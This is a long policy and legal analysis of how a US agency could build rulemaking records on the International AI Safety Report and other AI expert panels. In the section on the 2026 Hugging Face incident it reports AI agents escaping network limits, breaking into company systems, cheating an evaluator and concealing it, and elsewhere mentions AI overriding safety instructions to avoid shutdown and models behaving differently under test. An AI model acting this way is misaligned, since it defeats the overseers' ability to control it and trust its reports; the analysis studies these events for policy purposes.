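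The Report's central finding on biological weapons has a similar weakness. Developers had good reason to add safeguards when they could not rule out the danger, but OSHA made much the same argument when it said nobody had shown low doses of benzene to be safe. Under the benzene test, an agency could not impose safeguards only because it could not rule out a danger.

Stevens did describe one way to deal with incomplete knowledge. If OSHA properly set a limit of 5 parts per million, he wrote, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, to keep checking whether its assumptions were right. The monitoring would supplement a limit that the evidence already supported. This suggests that an AI agency that had justified a rule on cyber misuse might also require developers to test the same models for signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control. It is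 unclear whether a court would accept evidence about one danger as grounds for monitoring another, so Congress would do better to authorise the testing directly.

### How panels record dissent

Under the IPCC's principles, the assessment should represent differing scientific views where appropriate, while differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. IARC's preamble is more specific about scientific disagreement. If members of a Working Group interpret the evidence in significantly different ways, the monograph summarises each interpretation, gives the reasons for it and indicates how much support it had.

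The Report's procedures also let panel members record objections, but the 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of dissenting statements. IARC's approach would help a court more than the Report's references to "some experts", because a judge could see whether the agency had sided with most of the panel or with one member, and why the other side disagreed.

The 15-member committee that advised EPA on Yucca Mountain is a good example of recorded dissent. In the preface to the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the chair, Robert Fri, wrote that the members agreed on the answers to Congress's questions, the technical basis for health standards and most of the procedure for checking compliance. One member, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, disagreed about a single part of that procedure. Pigford and Fri's *EPA Yucca Mountain Standards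 Appendix* (1995) contains his statement and Fri's reply.

They disagreed about whose radiation dose the government should calculate. Nobody knows who will live near the mountain in 100,000 years. Most of the committee preferred to estimate where people would probably live and how they would use water, based on a present-day population. Pigford wanted to assume a subsistence farmer who spends a lifetime drinking contaminated groundwater and eating food grown with it. If that farmer was safe, he reasoned, so was everyone else with an ordinary diet and ordinary sensitivity to radiation. He listed several countries whose waste projects used similar assumptions, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

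He also argued that officials could manipulate the majority's method, because it averaged doses across areas whose boundaries they could choose. Suppose ten people near the site each receive 20 millirems a year, more than the limit of 15 that EPA later set. If officials extend the area to include 30 more people who receive 4 millirems each, the average falls to 8 and the site passes, although nobody's dose has changed.

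Fri replied that Pigford was making "fundamentally a policy argument rather than a scientific one". He was right that how cautious to be is a policy choice, since science cannot predict where people will live so far in the future. He was less convincing about the averaging, because whether redrawing a boundary lowers a method's answer is a mathematical question. Fri himself had written in the preface that no sharp line divides science from policy.

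EPA adopted neither approach and instead chose a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", a composite person with the average diet of the local population but with one or more factors that strongly affect exposure set at high values. It explained in the Federal Register (2001) that it had found no evidence of anyone living as a subsistence farmer at Yucca Mountain or in the path of its groundwater. It also considered the majority's approach more speculative than its own.

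When Nevada and others sued, the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year compliance period, on which the committee had been united, and left in place EPA's composite person, which concerned the one point on which the committee had been divided. The court did not rule on the legal effect of Pigford's dissent, so the case is only a loose precedent. But the dissent did not stop Congress, EPA or the court from treating the rest of the report as authoritative. It also gave EPA a specific argument to answer, which a phrase such as "some experts" does not.

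### What the Report's contributors disagree about

Some of the Report's contributors have taken public positions on AI risk. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They warned that companies were moving towards systems that act and pursue goals by themselves, and that people might irreversibly lose control of them. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt that development if necessary. They also proposed strict requirements that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain milestones.

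Arvind Narayanan and one of the Report's writers, Sayash Kapoor, took a very different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They thought that even if a model's goals were imperfect, people could keep control through familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they feared would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

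These authors disagree little about observed facts. Both sides accept that criminals use AI models and that the models have improved quickly on tests. They disagree more about the size of the evaluation gap between test scores and real-life performance, which researchers can investigate.

Most of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve, how quickly people will hand it important work and whether ordinary safeguards will hold. The two sides also favour different policies, licensing or stronger public defences, because they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events, no accepted theory for calculating the probability, and no way to check forecasters' record on events this rare.

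An agency should handle each kind of disagreement differently. It needs evidence to resolve a factual dispute. It can choose between forecasts if it explains its choice, and courts give agencies considerable latitude on predictions. A dispute about policy does not affect whether the science supports a finding, so neither Narayanan's dislike of licensing nor Bengio's support for it changes the strength of the Report's evidence on cyberattacks. The objection about method is the most damaging to a rule on loss of control, because if a court accepted it, an agency could not fill the gap in the Report by asking experts for probability estimates.

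Both sides have supported incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so a rule limited to these measures would face less expert opposition than a licensing system. But these writings date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so an agency should ask the authors for their current views before relying on these writings.

### Can a report without a shared estimate count as a consensus?

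Opponents of a rule could argue that the Report usefully lists opinions about loss of control but doesn't establish a consensus that could support the rule. When EPA adopted the IPCC's "very likely", it was citing a collective judgment expressed on a defined scale. The Report has no shared estimate for loss of control, and the core findings on which its contributors agree are too general to provide one. Readers can't even tell whether five or 95 of the roughly 100 contributors consider the danger serious. On this view, an agency that cited the Report for the size of that risk would be using its own judgment while invoking the panel's prestige.

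Defenders can answer that a report is more informative when it records disagreement, because it shows where agreement ends. A panel under pressure to agree might settle on vague wording or leave out the disputed question. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. They then report that by late 2025 researchers had observed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, so a reader can separate the observation from the forecasts. Disagreement among contributors can also add credibility. When advisers whose views differ as much as Hinton's and Narayanan's contribute to a report that finds strong evidence of criminal use of AI, the finding is more credible than it would be from a panel of like-minded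 people.

Contributors did not sign every sentence and may have let some pass without agreeing, which limits the defenders' argument. The defenders are still right that the Report is good evidence of a consensus that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but the opponents are right that it is no evidence of a consensus on the probability of losing control of AI. An agency could cite the Report to show that respected experts take that danger seriously, but would have to defend any estimate of the risk as its own.

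### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Contributors have also argued about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. Stephen Casper, who belongs to the Report's writing group, warned with Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They said that industries had used calls for evidence-based policy to delay regulation before, citing tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985.

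The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because the industry was disputing a strong official finding, the US Surgeon General's 1964 conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. No comparable finding exists for loss of control, and some of the doubts come from independent academics. Fossil fuels in 1985 are the closer comparison because the science was less settled.

Bommasani and 19 co-authors defended evidence-based policy the same year in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*. They asked what should count as evidence, how it should inform decisions and how policy could produce more of it. Five of the 20, including Narayanan, contributed to the 2026 Report as writers or senior advisers.

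The two groups are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, because both want governments to help produce evidence. Casper and colleagues argued that regulation should first aim to make the risks easier to identify, study and debate. They set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. The computer scientist Dawn Song signed both Bommasani's article and the 2024 warning by Bengio, Hinton and Russell, so the authors don't form two fixed camps.

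An agency cannot settle this argument, because its statute determines how much evidence it needs. If Congress used the benzene test, the agency could not accept less evidence just because Casper and colleagues had persuaded it that the test demands too much. Nor could a company that calls for evidence-based policy hold the agency to a stricter standard than a precautionary statute sets. The debate is more useful to Congress, which could start by authorising rules that require companies to disclose information. The case for such rules rests on gaps in the evidence, which are among the best-documented parts of the Report.

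The benzene case adds a reason to fill those gaps early. OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although studies conflicted on whether the chemical passes through skin. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the question, and the appeals court held that OSHA should have obtained the result before imposing the ban. The Supreme Court struck down the ban for another reason, without deciding that point. A company could still use the appeals court's reasoning against an agency that regulated AI before running a quick, inexpensive test. The argument would be weaker if the decisive experiment were illegal or dangerous, as some biological weapons experiments would be.

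### How a challenger could quote the Report against the rule

A company that sued over a rule based on the Report would probably quote the Report as often as the agency did. All quotations in this table come from the executive summary.

| Subject | For the agency | For the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" | "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain" |
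| Loss of control | AI systems "are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
| Timing | "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" | "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions" |

In the rows on loss of control and timing, each side would be quoting a different half of the same sentence. A challenger could also quote India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who wrote in a foreword that risk management frameworks are "still immature" and that there are "significant evidence gaps". The agency could answer that a minister's foreword is not one of the panel's findings, but the challenger could find similar statements in the chapters.

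None of these quotations would decide a case by itself. EPA lost *Massachusetts v. EPA* after quoting several paragraphs of scientific doubt, because it had not connected them to the question in the statute. A challenger would have to make that connection too. Under a precautionary law, uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders will gain more does not show that criminal use of AI is harmless. But if the law requires the agency to establish a significant risk, that uncertainty would seriously weaken the agency's case, because it concerns the size of the risk.

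An agency that quoted only the half of a sentence that suited it would help the challenger, because judges examine the whole record and would see the other half. If the agency had quoted the entire sentence on loss of control and explained why the systems' improvement justified requiring tests before they became dangerous, the company could not accuse it of hiding the first half.

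## Could newer or more official AI panels fill the gaps?

The Report covers evidence that appeared before December 2025, and a year later some of its statements about AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) are out of date. The UN has since set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel with a role in enforcement, and researchers have proposed other bodies. None of these would serve a US agency better than the Report today, although a National Academies study probably would if someone commissioned one.

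### How long agents can work

According to the Report, AI agents in late 2025 could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025.

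An agency should not tell a court that agents went from half an hour to 27 hours in a year, because the two figures use different success rates. One is for tasks agents complete "reliably", which must mean more than half the time, and the other is for tasks they complete half the time. Comparing METR's own two figures is fairer but still rough, because METR changed the tasks.

The change in the trend is easier to use. The Report put the doubling time for task length at about seven months, and METR now puts it at about 3.6. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

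2^(12/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about ten. An annual report could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten before the next edition appears. In July 2026 the UN Panel gave a range of four to seven months for the doubling time, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters, and METR's newer estimate already falls outside that range.

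Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the danger. A criminal can run an agent again if it fails, and two independent tries at 50% succeed at least once 75% of the time. But an agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row without help would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. METR's measure is therefore more relevant to misuse than to loss of control, which would probably require an agent to work for a long time without a serious mistake.

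### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a web page on which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces its September brief on the incident. No person directed the individual steps. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days.

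The incident affects two of the Report's statements. The first was that nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely without human help. The Hugging Face breach comes close, although people at OpenAI had set the task. Scientific American reports that they had also loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to see everything the models could do.

The other statement was that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These closely match the Report's tendency, ability and opportunity. But the activity was stopped,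 and the Report had based its judgment partly on whether systems could keep running when people tried to shut them down. The incident therefore weakens the Report's reassurance but doesn't show that it was wrong.

The two bodies also define loss of control differently. The Report's definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The UN Panel's brief uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident arguably meets the UN Panel's definition, at least for the days before anyone at OpenAI noticed, but not the Report's. An agency that cited both documents would have to state which definition it was using, or a challenger could accuse it of proving a mild version of the danger and regulating a severe one.

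Experts disagree about what went wrong. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had "not gone rogue" but had cheated to do what it was asked. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN Panel had blamed the model for the company's failures of secure design and oversight, and that ordinary legal liability would be a better response than technical fixes. They also objected that the brief described the agents as having human motives, for example by saying they "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

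The criticism of the language is fair, and an agency should describe what the agents did without using that language. The charge that the UN Panel ignored the company's failures is less convincing. In its press release, the Panel gives the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", before turning to the graver worry that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A regulator can leave much of the dispute unresolved, because either explanation supports a rule that developers must test dangerous models in secure surroundings and watch them closely. A rule about how companies train their models would depend on the UN Panel's explanation, so the agency would have to defend it against these critics.

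The evidence comes largely from the companies. The UN Panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a METR investigation and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cautions that METR's review for OpenAI was meant to be short and to answer a specific set of questions, not to find the root cause. An agency would do better to put the disclosures and METR's findings directly in its record than to rely on the brief's account of them.

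The brief also does not fill the Report's largest gap, because it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. Tucker and colleagues quote it as stating, of outcomes such as human extinction, that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". An agency with a statute like the one in the benzene case would still have no figure for the size of the risk. The UN Panel made no recommendations either, though it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

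### What authority the UN Panel has

The UN Panel has a stronger formal mandate than the Report. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 and told it to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year, with the option of writing thematic briefs. The assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" for every country, as Euronews (2026) reported. The members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

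The United States voted against the appointments to the UN Panel. That vote, like its refusal to back the Report, has no bearing on whether the findings are right. But it means that US officials are unlikely to cite the panel under the present administration, and that a later administration could not claim American support for it. The consensus of August 2025 helps only a little, because the assembly agreed only to create the panel and did not endorse any findings.

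The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The *Preliminary Report* describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements while being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so it is much broader than the International AI Safety Report. According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*, its central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

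Some of the UN Panel's wording would be a problem under a strict statute. The news outlet Rudaw quotes the statement that "[t]here are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". At the launch, Bengio similarly warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Under the benzene test, the lack of such a guarantee would not be enough to justify a rule. Under a precautionary law, an agency could cite such statements in its case, but it would do better to rely on the cases of disobedience that the UN Panel describes, including laboratory tests in which AI systems overrode safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

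### What the UN Panel has not explained about itself

EPA won in 2012 partly because it had evaluated how the IPCC and the other bodies worked. An agency would find it hard to evaluate the UN Panel in the same way. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, which does not set out how the panel should write its rules. The IPCC's member governments adopted its rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval, but the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to devise the panel's rules themselves. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, which matters because the only detailed UN account of the Hugging Face incident is a brief.

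The critics had made a similar complaint in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel's report did not explain how its members had assessed evidence, chosen priorities or settled disagreements. The report noted that "no member endorses every point" but presented what they called a smoothed consensus, even though the panel's mandate asks it to report disagreements. It also warned that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of having a panel.

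The panel's funding and its members' jobs also raise questions about its independence. The preliminary report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions for this funding, and no declarations of members' interests, but said this was not evidence of capture. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*) alleged in the British newspaper *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

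The FDA might have openly waived its menthol advisers' conflicts of interest, but an agency has no power to waive a UN expert's, and it cannot disclose interests that the UN has not published. At best, it could cite only findings that it could check against other sources.

The UN Panel has two advantages over the IPCC. No government approves the Panel's text, so nobody can object that diplomats negotiated the wording line by line. The Panel is also much faster, having published a preliminary report five months after its members were approved, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment.

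### Does agreement between Bengio's two panels count twice?

Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. If an agency told a court that two international bodies had separately reached the same conclusion, a challenger would point out that Bengio helps lead both. The challenger would also have some evidence that the two bodies think alike, since both describe the evidence dilemma and Bengio explained the 2026 incident by citing conditions much like those in the Report.

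He has the final word on the Report, but he is one of 40 members of the UN Panel, and the other 39 could disagree with him. The larger problem is that both groups read many of the same studies. If both groups cite a test that makes agents look more capable than they are, they will make the same mistake whether or not they share a member. EPA's critics made the same point about American climate reports that cited the IPCC.

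The agency can still count the UN Panel's brief as new evidence on events after the Report was finished. On questions that both documents cover, the agency should present their agreement as one view that a second group of experts did not reject.

Bengio's other roles have also drawn attention. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that the British government announced in April 2025 that it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition. The government's first stated reason was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl complains that, although each role may be properly managed, nobody has shown who checks how they fit together. This gap in oversight doesn't prove bias, and an agency could largely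 address it by describing the roles in its proposal.

### The Report's own updates

The Report's team can also publish focused assessments between annual reports. It released two short "key updates" between the first and second editions. The first covered AI's capabilities and risks, and the second, which the UK government published in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both came out before the 2026 edition, so they cannot bring it up to date.

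The second update also shows why an agency should copy figures with their conditions attached. It reported that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance *p* of success on each one would satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5

which gives about 7%. "Safeguards fail half the time" and "safeguards stop 93% of attacks" could describe the same model. An agency that left out the ten attempts would mislead its readers in one direction or the other.

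The same chair oversees the updates, so they share most of the Report's strengths and weaknesses. An update on the events of 2026 would be more useful to a US agency than the UN Panel's brief, mainly because the agency could describe how the update was produced.

### A panel with legal powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates the only panel discussed here that can trigger enforcement against a particular model. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects experts who must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly. Article 90 lets them send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market.

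The experts only issue alerts, and the Commission decides how to respond. Under *U.S. Telecom*, an American court would probably treat the alerts as advice, not subdelegation.

An alert would be less useful as evidence in a US rulemaking because it would concern a single model, while a rule needs findings about a class of models. The experts might also have relied on confidential company documents, which a US agency could not show to commenters. If they published a reasoned alert about a model that Americans also use, the agency could cite it as a sign of danger and then look for evidence it could disclose.

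### Why an Academies study would carry the most weight

The National Academies appear not to have published a consensus study of frontier AI as a whole. The closest is probably *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study on biosecurity. Its committee concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules but not yet a new virus from scratch. The study focused on specialised biological tools, so it would help with at most one part of a frontier AI rule. The committee also finished its work before the latest models existed.

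A new Academies study would fit American law better than anything the UN or the Report's team could produce. It would follow the process that Congress specified for the Academies, and its peer review would generally be presumed adequate under OMB's rules. The agency would also help write the Statement of Task, so it could ask the committee how many additional attacks on hospitals AI causes. The Report does not answer that question because nobody asked its writers to. Even a finding that the data were insufficient to answer it would be useful.

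The usual objection to an Academies study is that it would take too long. By METR's estimate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow tenfold during a year-long study. But the Academies can work faster. They published their review of the climate evidence in September 2025, within two months of EPA's proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. They had already studied climate change for decades, though, while a committee on frontier AI would have less earlier work to build on and would need evidence that companies keep private.

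### Would a conference do better?

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to fill a different gap by forming scientific consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence. He treats this as separate from producing evidence and synthesizing it. He considers the Report the best synthesis available but thinks it should remain only a synthesis, because writing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. In his view, no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy existed when he wrote, which was before the UN created its panel.

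He favors NeurIPS for its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and it already has an online system through which researchers could comment on drafts. He rejects the international AI summits because they change with politics. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the 2023 summit of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", while Vice President JD Vance said at the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

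Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and attracts many industry researchers, but he thinks rules like those it uses for reviewing papers could manage the conflicts of interest. This seems optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from a single paper, but a finding that frontier models are dangerous would affect the employers of a large share of the participants. An agency also needs experts other than AI researchers, such as people who know how hospitals respond to cyberattacks or how hard it is to grow a virus.

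The proposal has not yet produced anything an agency could cite. If NeurIPS ran a trial, the most valuable result would be an agreed probability scale, which the Report lacks and other panels could adopt.

### The risk of understatement

A cautious panel can mislead readers by understating a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants liked the idea of a body similar to the IPCC that would combine several independently built risk models. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. A similar body for AI would face the same pressure from companies and from countries competing to lead the field.

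The workshop paper gives this warning in a few sentences and does not test it. Tucker and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They think the UN Panel gives too much space to catastrophe and too little to the harms of existing systems. Both pressures could act on the same panel.

If the workshop's concern is right, a finding of danger that survived pressure to tone it down deserves more trust, while a panel's failure to find a danger deserves less. The Report's "strong evidence" of criminal use would then, if anything, be an understatement. An agency that declined to regulate because no panel had reported a serious risk would need to ask whether panels had been free to report one.

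Jackson and colleagues see no perfect design for a panel. Wide participation makes it more legitimate but also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist group can move faster but may struggle to win trust or get access to information.

### Which panel an agency should use now

The table compares the candidates for a US rulemaking as of December 2026. The entries on the Academies and NeurIPS concern studies that do not exist yet.

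| Source | Authority in the US | Independence | Speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Weak, since the government declined to back the 2026 edition | Chair has the final say; companies review drafts | Yearly, with occasional updates | Detailed chapters, but no probability scale |
| UN Panel | Weak, since the US voted against its members | No government approval, but little disclosure of interests | Yearly, with briefs between | Broad findings; no estimate for severe loss of control |
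| EU scientific panel | None | The law requires independence from AI providers | Can act when it suspects a risk | High, but for one model at a time |
| National Academies | Strong | Set out in federal law | Usually slow | High if the agency asks the right question |
| NeurIPS | None | Depends on industry funding | Unknown | Could adopt fixed terms for likelihood |

The Report is the best existing assessment. It has published procedures, names its contributors, marks company-written sources and explains in detail why it reaches most of its conclusions. For anything about agents, however, the agency would have to add METR's measurements and the evidence from the Hugging Face incident, because the Report's account is too old. The UN Panel's brief can support that newer evidence but should not replace it. If the agency had a year before it needed to propose a rule, it should also commission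 an assessment from the Academies.

### What a purpose-built panel would need

Congress or an agency could design a better panel than any of these. Its most important feature would be a question taken from the statute. If asked how much a given safeguard reduces successful attacks, the panel would have to give a number or explain why it couldn't. A request for "the state of the science" will produce a general answer, like the Report's.

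A panel should update its assessments after major events as well as on a schedule. The experts at the workshop generally agreed that a panel should re-estimate risk when the evidence changes substantially, for example after the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an assumption behind the old estimate. They suggested keeping a list of assumptions, each with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that the panel could see which ones a new event had undermined. Under this system, the Hugging Face incident would have led the panel to revisit its conclusion about agents' abilities within weeks, without rewriting its chapters on biological weapons.

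A quick update gets less review, so the panel should limit it to what has happened and what that changes, and leave forecasts to the full assessment. It should also give every version a fixed number and keep the old ones available, because a judge has to know which text the agency read. The UN Panel issued its September brief as an "advance unedited version" that it may replace.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, but would let each smaller working group include up to three specialists with industry ties. That is a sensible compromise, because companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Tucker and colleagues would add published declarations of interests, rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding so that no donor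 could be linked to a particular finding. They also want the panel to set out competing views, use calibrated language, and record how much support each view had, as IARC does.

Access to what companies know is the hardest feature to provide. Workshop participants favoured sharing detailed risk information only with trusted technical bodies, publishing the broader conclusions, and legally protecting companies that report a danger early. This arrangement would give the panel better evidence than the Report's writers had, but it conflicts with the rule that an agency may not keep critical data from commenters. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring the panel to summarise publicly any confidential evidence behind a finding, in enough detail for an outside expert to challenge the finding.

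## How would an agency build a record on the Report?

No agency has yet based a rule on the Report, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an agency proposes two duties for every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- test each new frontier model for cyber and biological misuse before releasing it;
- report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours.

The revenue threshold comes from New York's and California's AI laws, and the 72-hour deadline from New York's. Suppose also that Congress has authorised such duties on two conditions. The agency must judge that frontier AI models may reasonably be anticipated to contribute to serious harm to the public, and the duties must reduce that harm at a reasonable cost. The first condition follows the precautionary wording of the Clean Air Act. The second requires more than EPA had to show in its endangerment finding. The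 imagined statute does not name a panel, and courts would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The legal conclusions below about this rule are inferences from decided cases.

### The five findings

The agency would need five findings, and the Report supports them very unevenly.

| Finding | What the Report supports | What it leaves open | What the agency must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks; developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons | How much extra harm AI causes, and how far a lack of materials still stops would-be attackers | Incident data from 2026 and newer studies of how much models help novices |
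| The covered models contribute to it | Attackers use general-purpose AI, and one developer reported a largely automated intrusion with its own models | Which developers' models attackers use, and whether they would switch to others | Misuse reports from the covered companies, and a comparison with freely available models |
| The revenue threshold is sensible | Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Any link between a company's revenue and the danger of its models | A list of developers above and below the line, with the abilities of their models |
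| Testing reduces the risk | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests before release | Whether test results predict real-world danger | Evidence of what past tests caught and missed, and a requirement to act on a bad result |
| The costs are justified | Almost nothing | The price of testing and of delayed releases | A cost estimate, compared with the harm that testing might prevent |

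The agency could make the first finding largely from the Report, at least for cyberattacks. It should admit that, as the Report notes, much of the evidence consists of security analyses by AI companies.

The revenue threshold would be one of the easier parts of the rule to attack. The agency could argue that only a rich company can afford to develop a leading model. But a start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could also afford to, and the rule would exempt it. The agency also could not just copy the states, because it has to give a reason for its number, while a legislature may settle on one as a compromise. California's bill first had no revenue threshold, then one of $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to a September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy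 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The act's own findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), include a warning that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

The best reason is probably the practical one that the largest companies can most easily bear the cost. An agency may also deal with a large problem in stages, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The agency would still need to show that the companies above the line make most of the models it is worried about.

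The definition of a frontier model raises a similar issue. Both states cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York also counts the computing power a developer uses to refine a model after its original training, which matters because Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements have increasingly come from such refinement. New York's total leaves out the computing power models use to answer questions.

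### Does testing work, and is it worth the cost?

The most damaging passage for a testing rule is the Report's finding that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk. The agency could answer that an imperfect test is still useful, particularly when it finds a danger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 60 of them, and it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones:

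- chance that a flagged model is dangerous = 60 / (60 + 45) = 57%
- chance that a model that passes is dangerous = 40 / (40 + 855) = 4.5%

Before the test, the chance was 10% for every model. A flag is therefore a good reason to require safeguards, but a pass is not proof of safety. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for frontier models. If dangerous models recognise the test and behave differently, it would catch a smaller share of them. The agency should state that passing does not certify a model as safe, and require developers to add protections if a test finds a serious danger. If the rule required a test but nothing afterwards, a challenger could fairly ask how the rule would reduce harm.

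An agency would need less evidence of this kind to require incident reporting. The Report found little systematic data on how often most harms occur, and incident reports would supply some.

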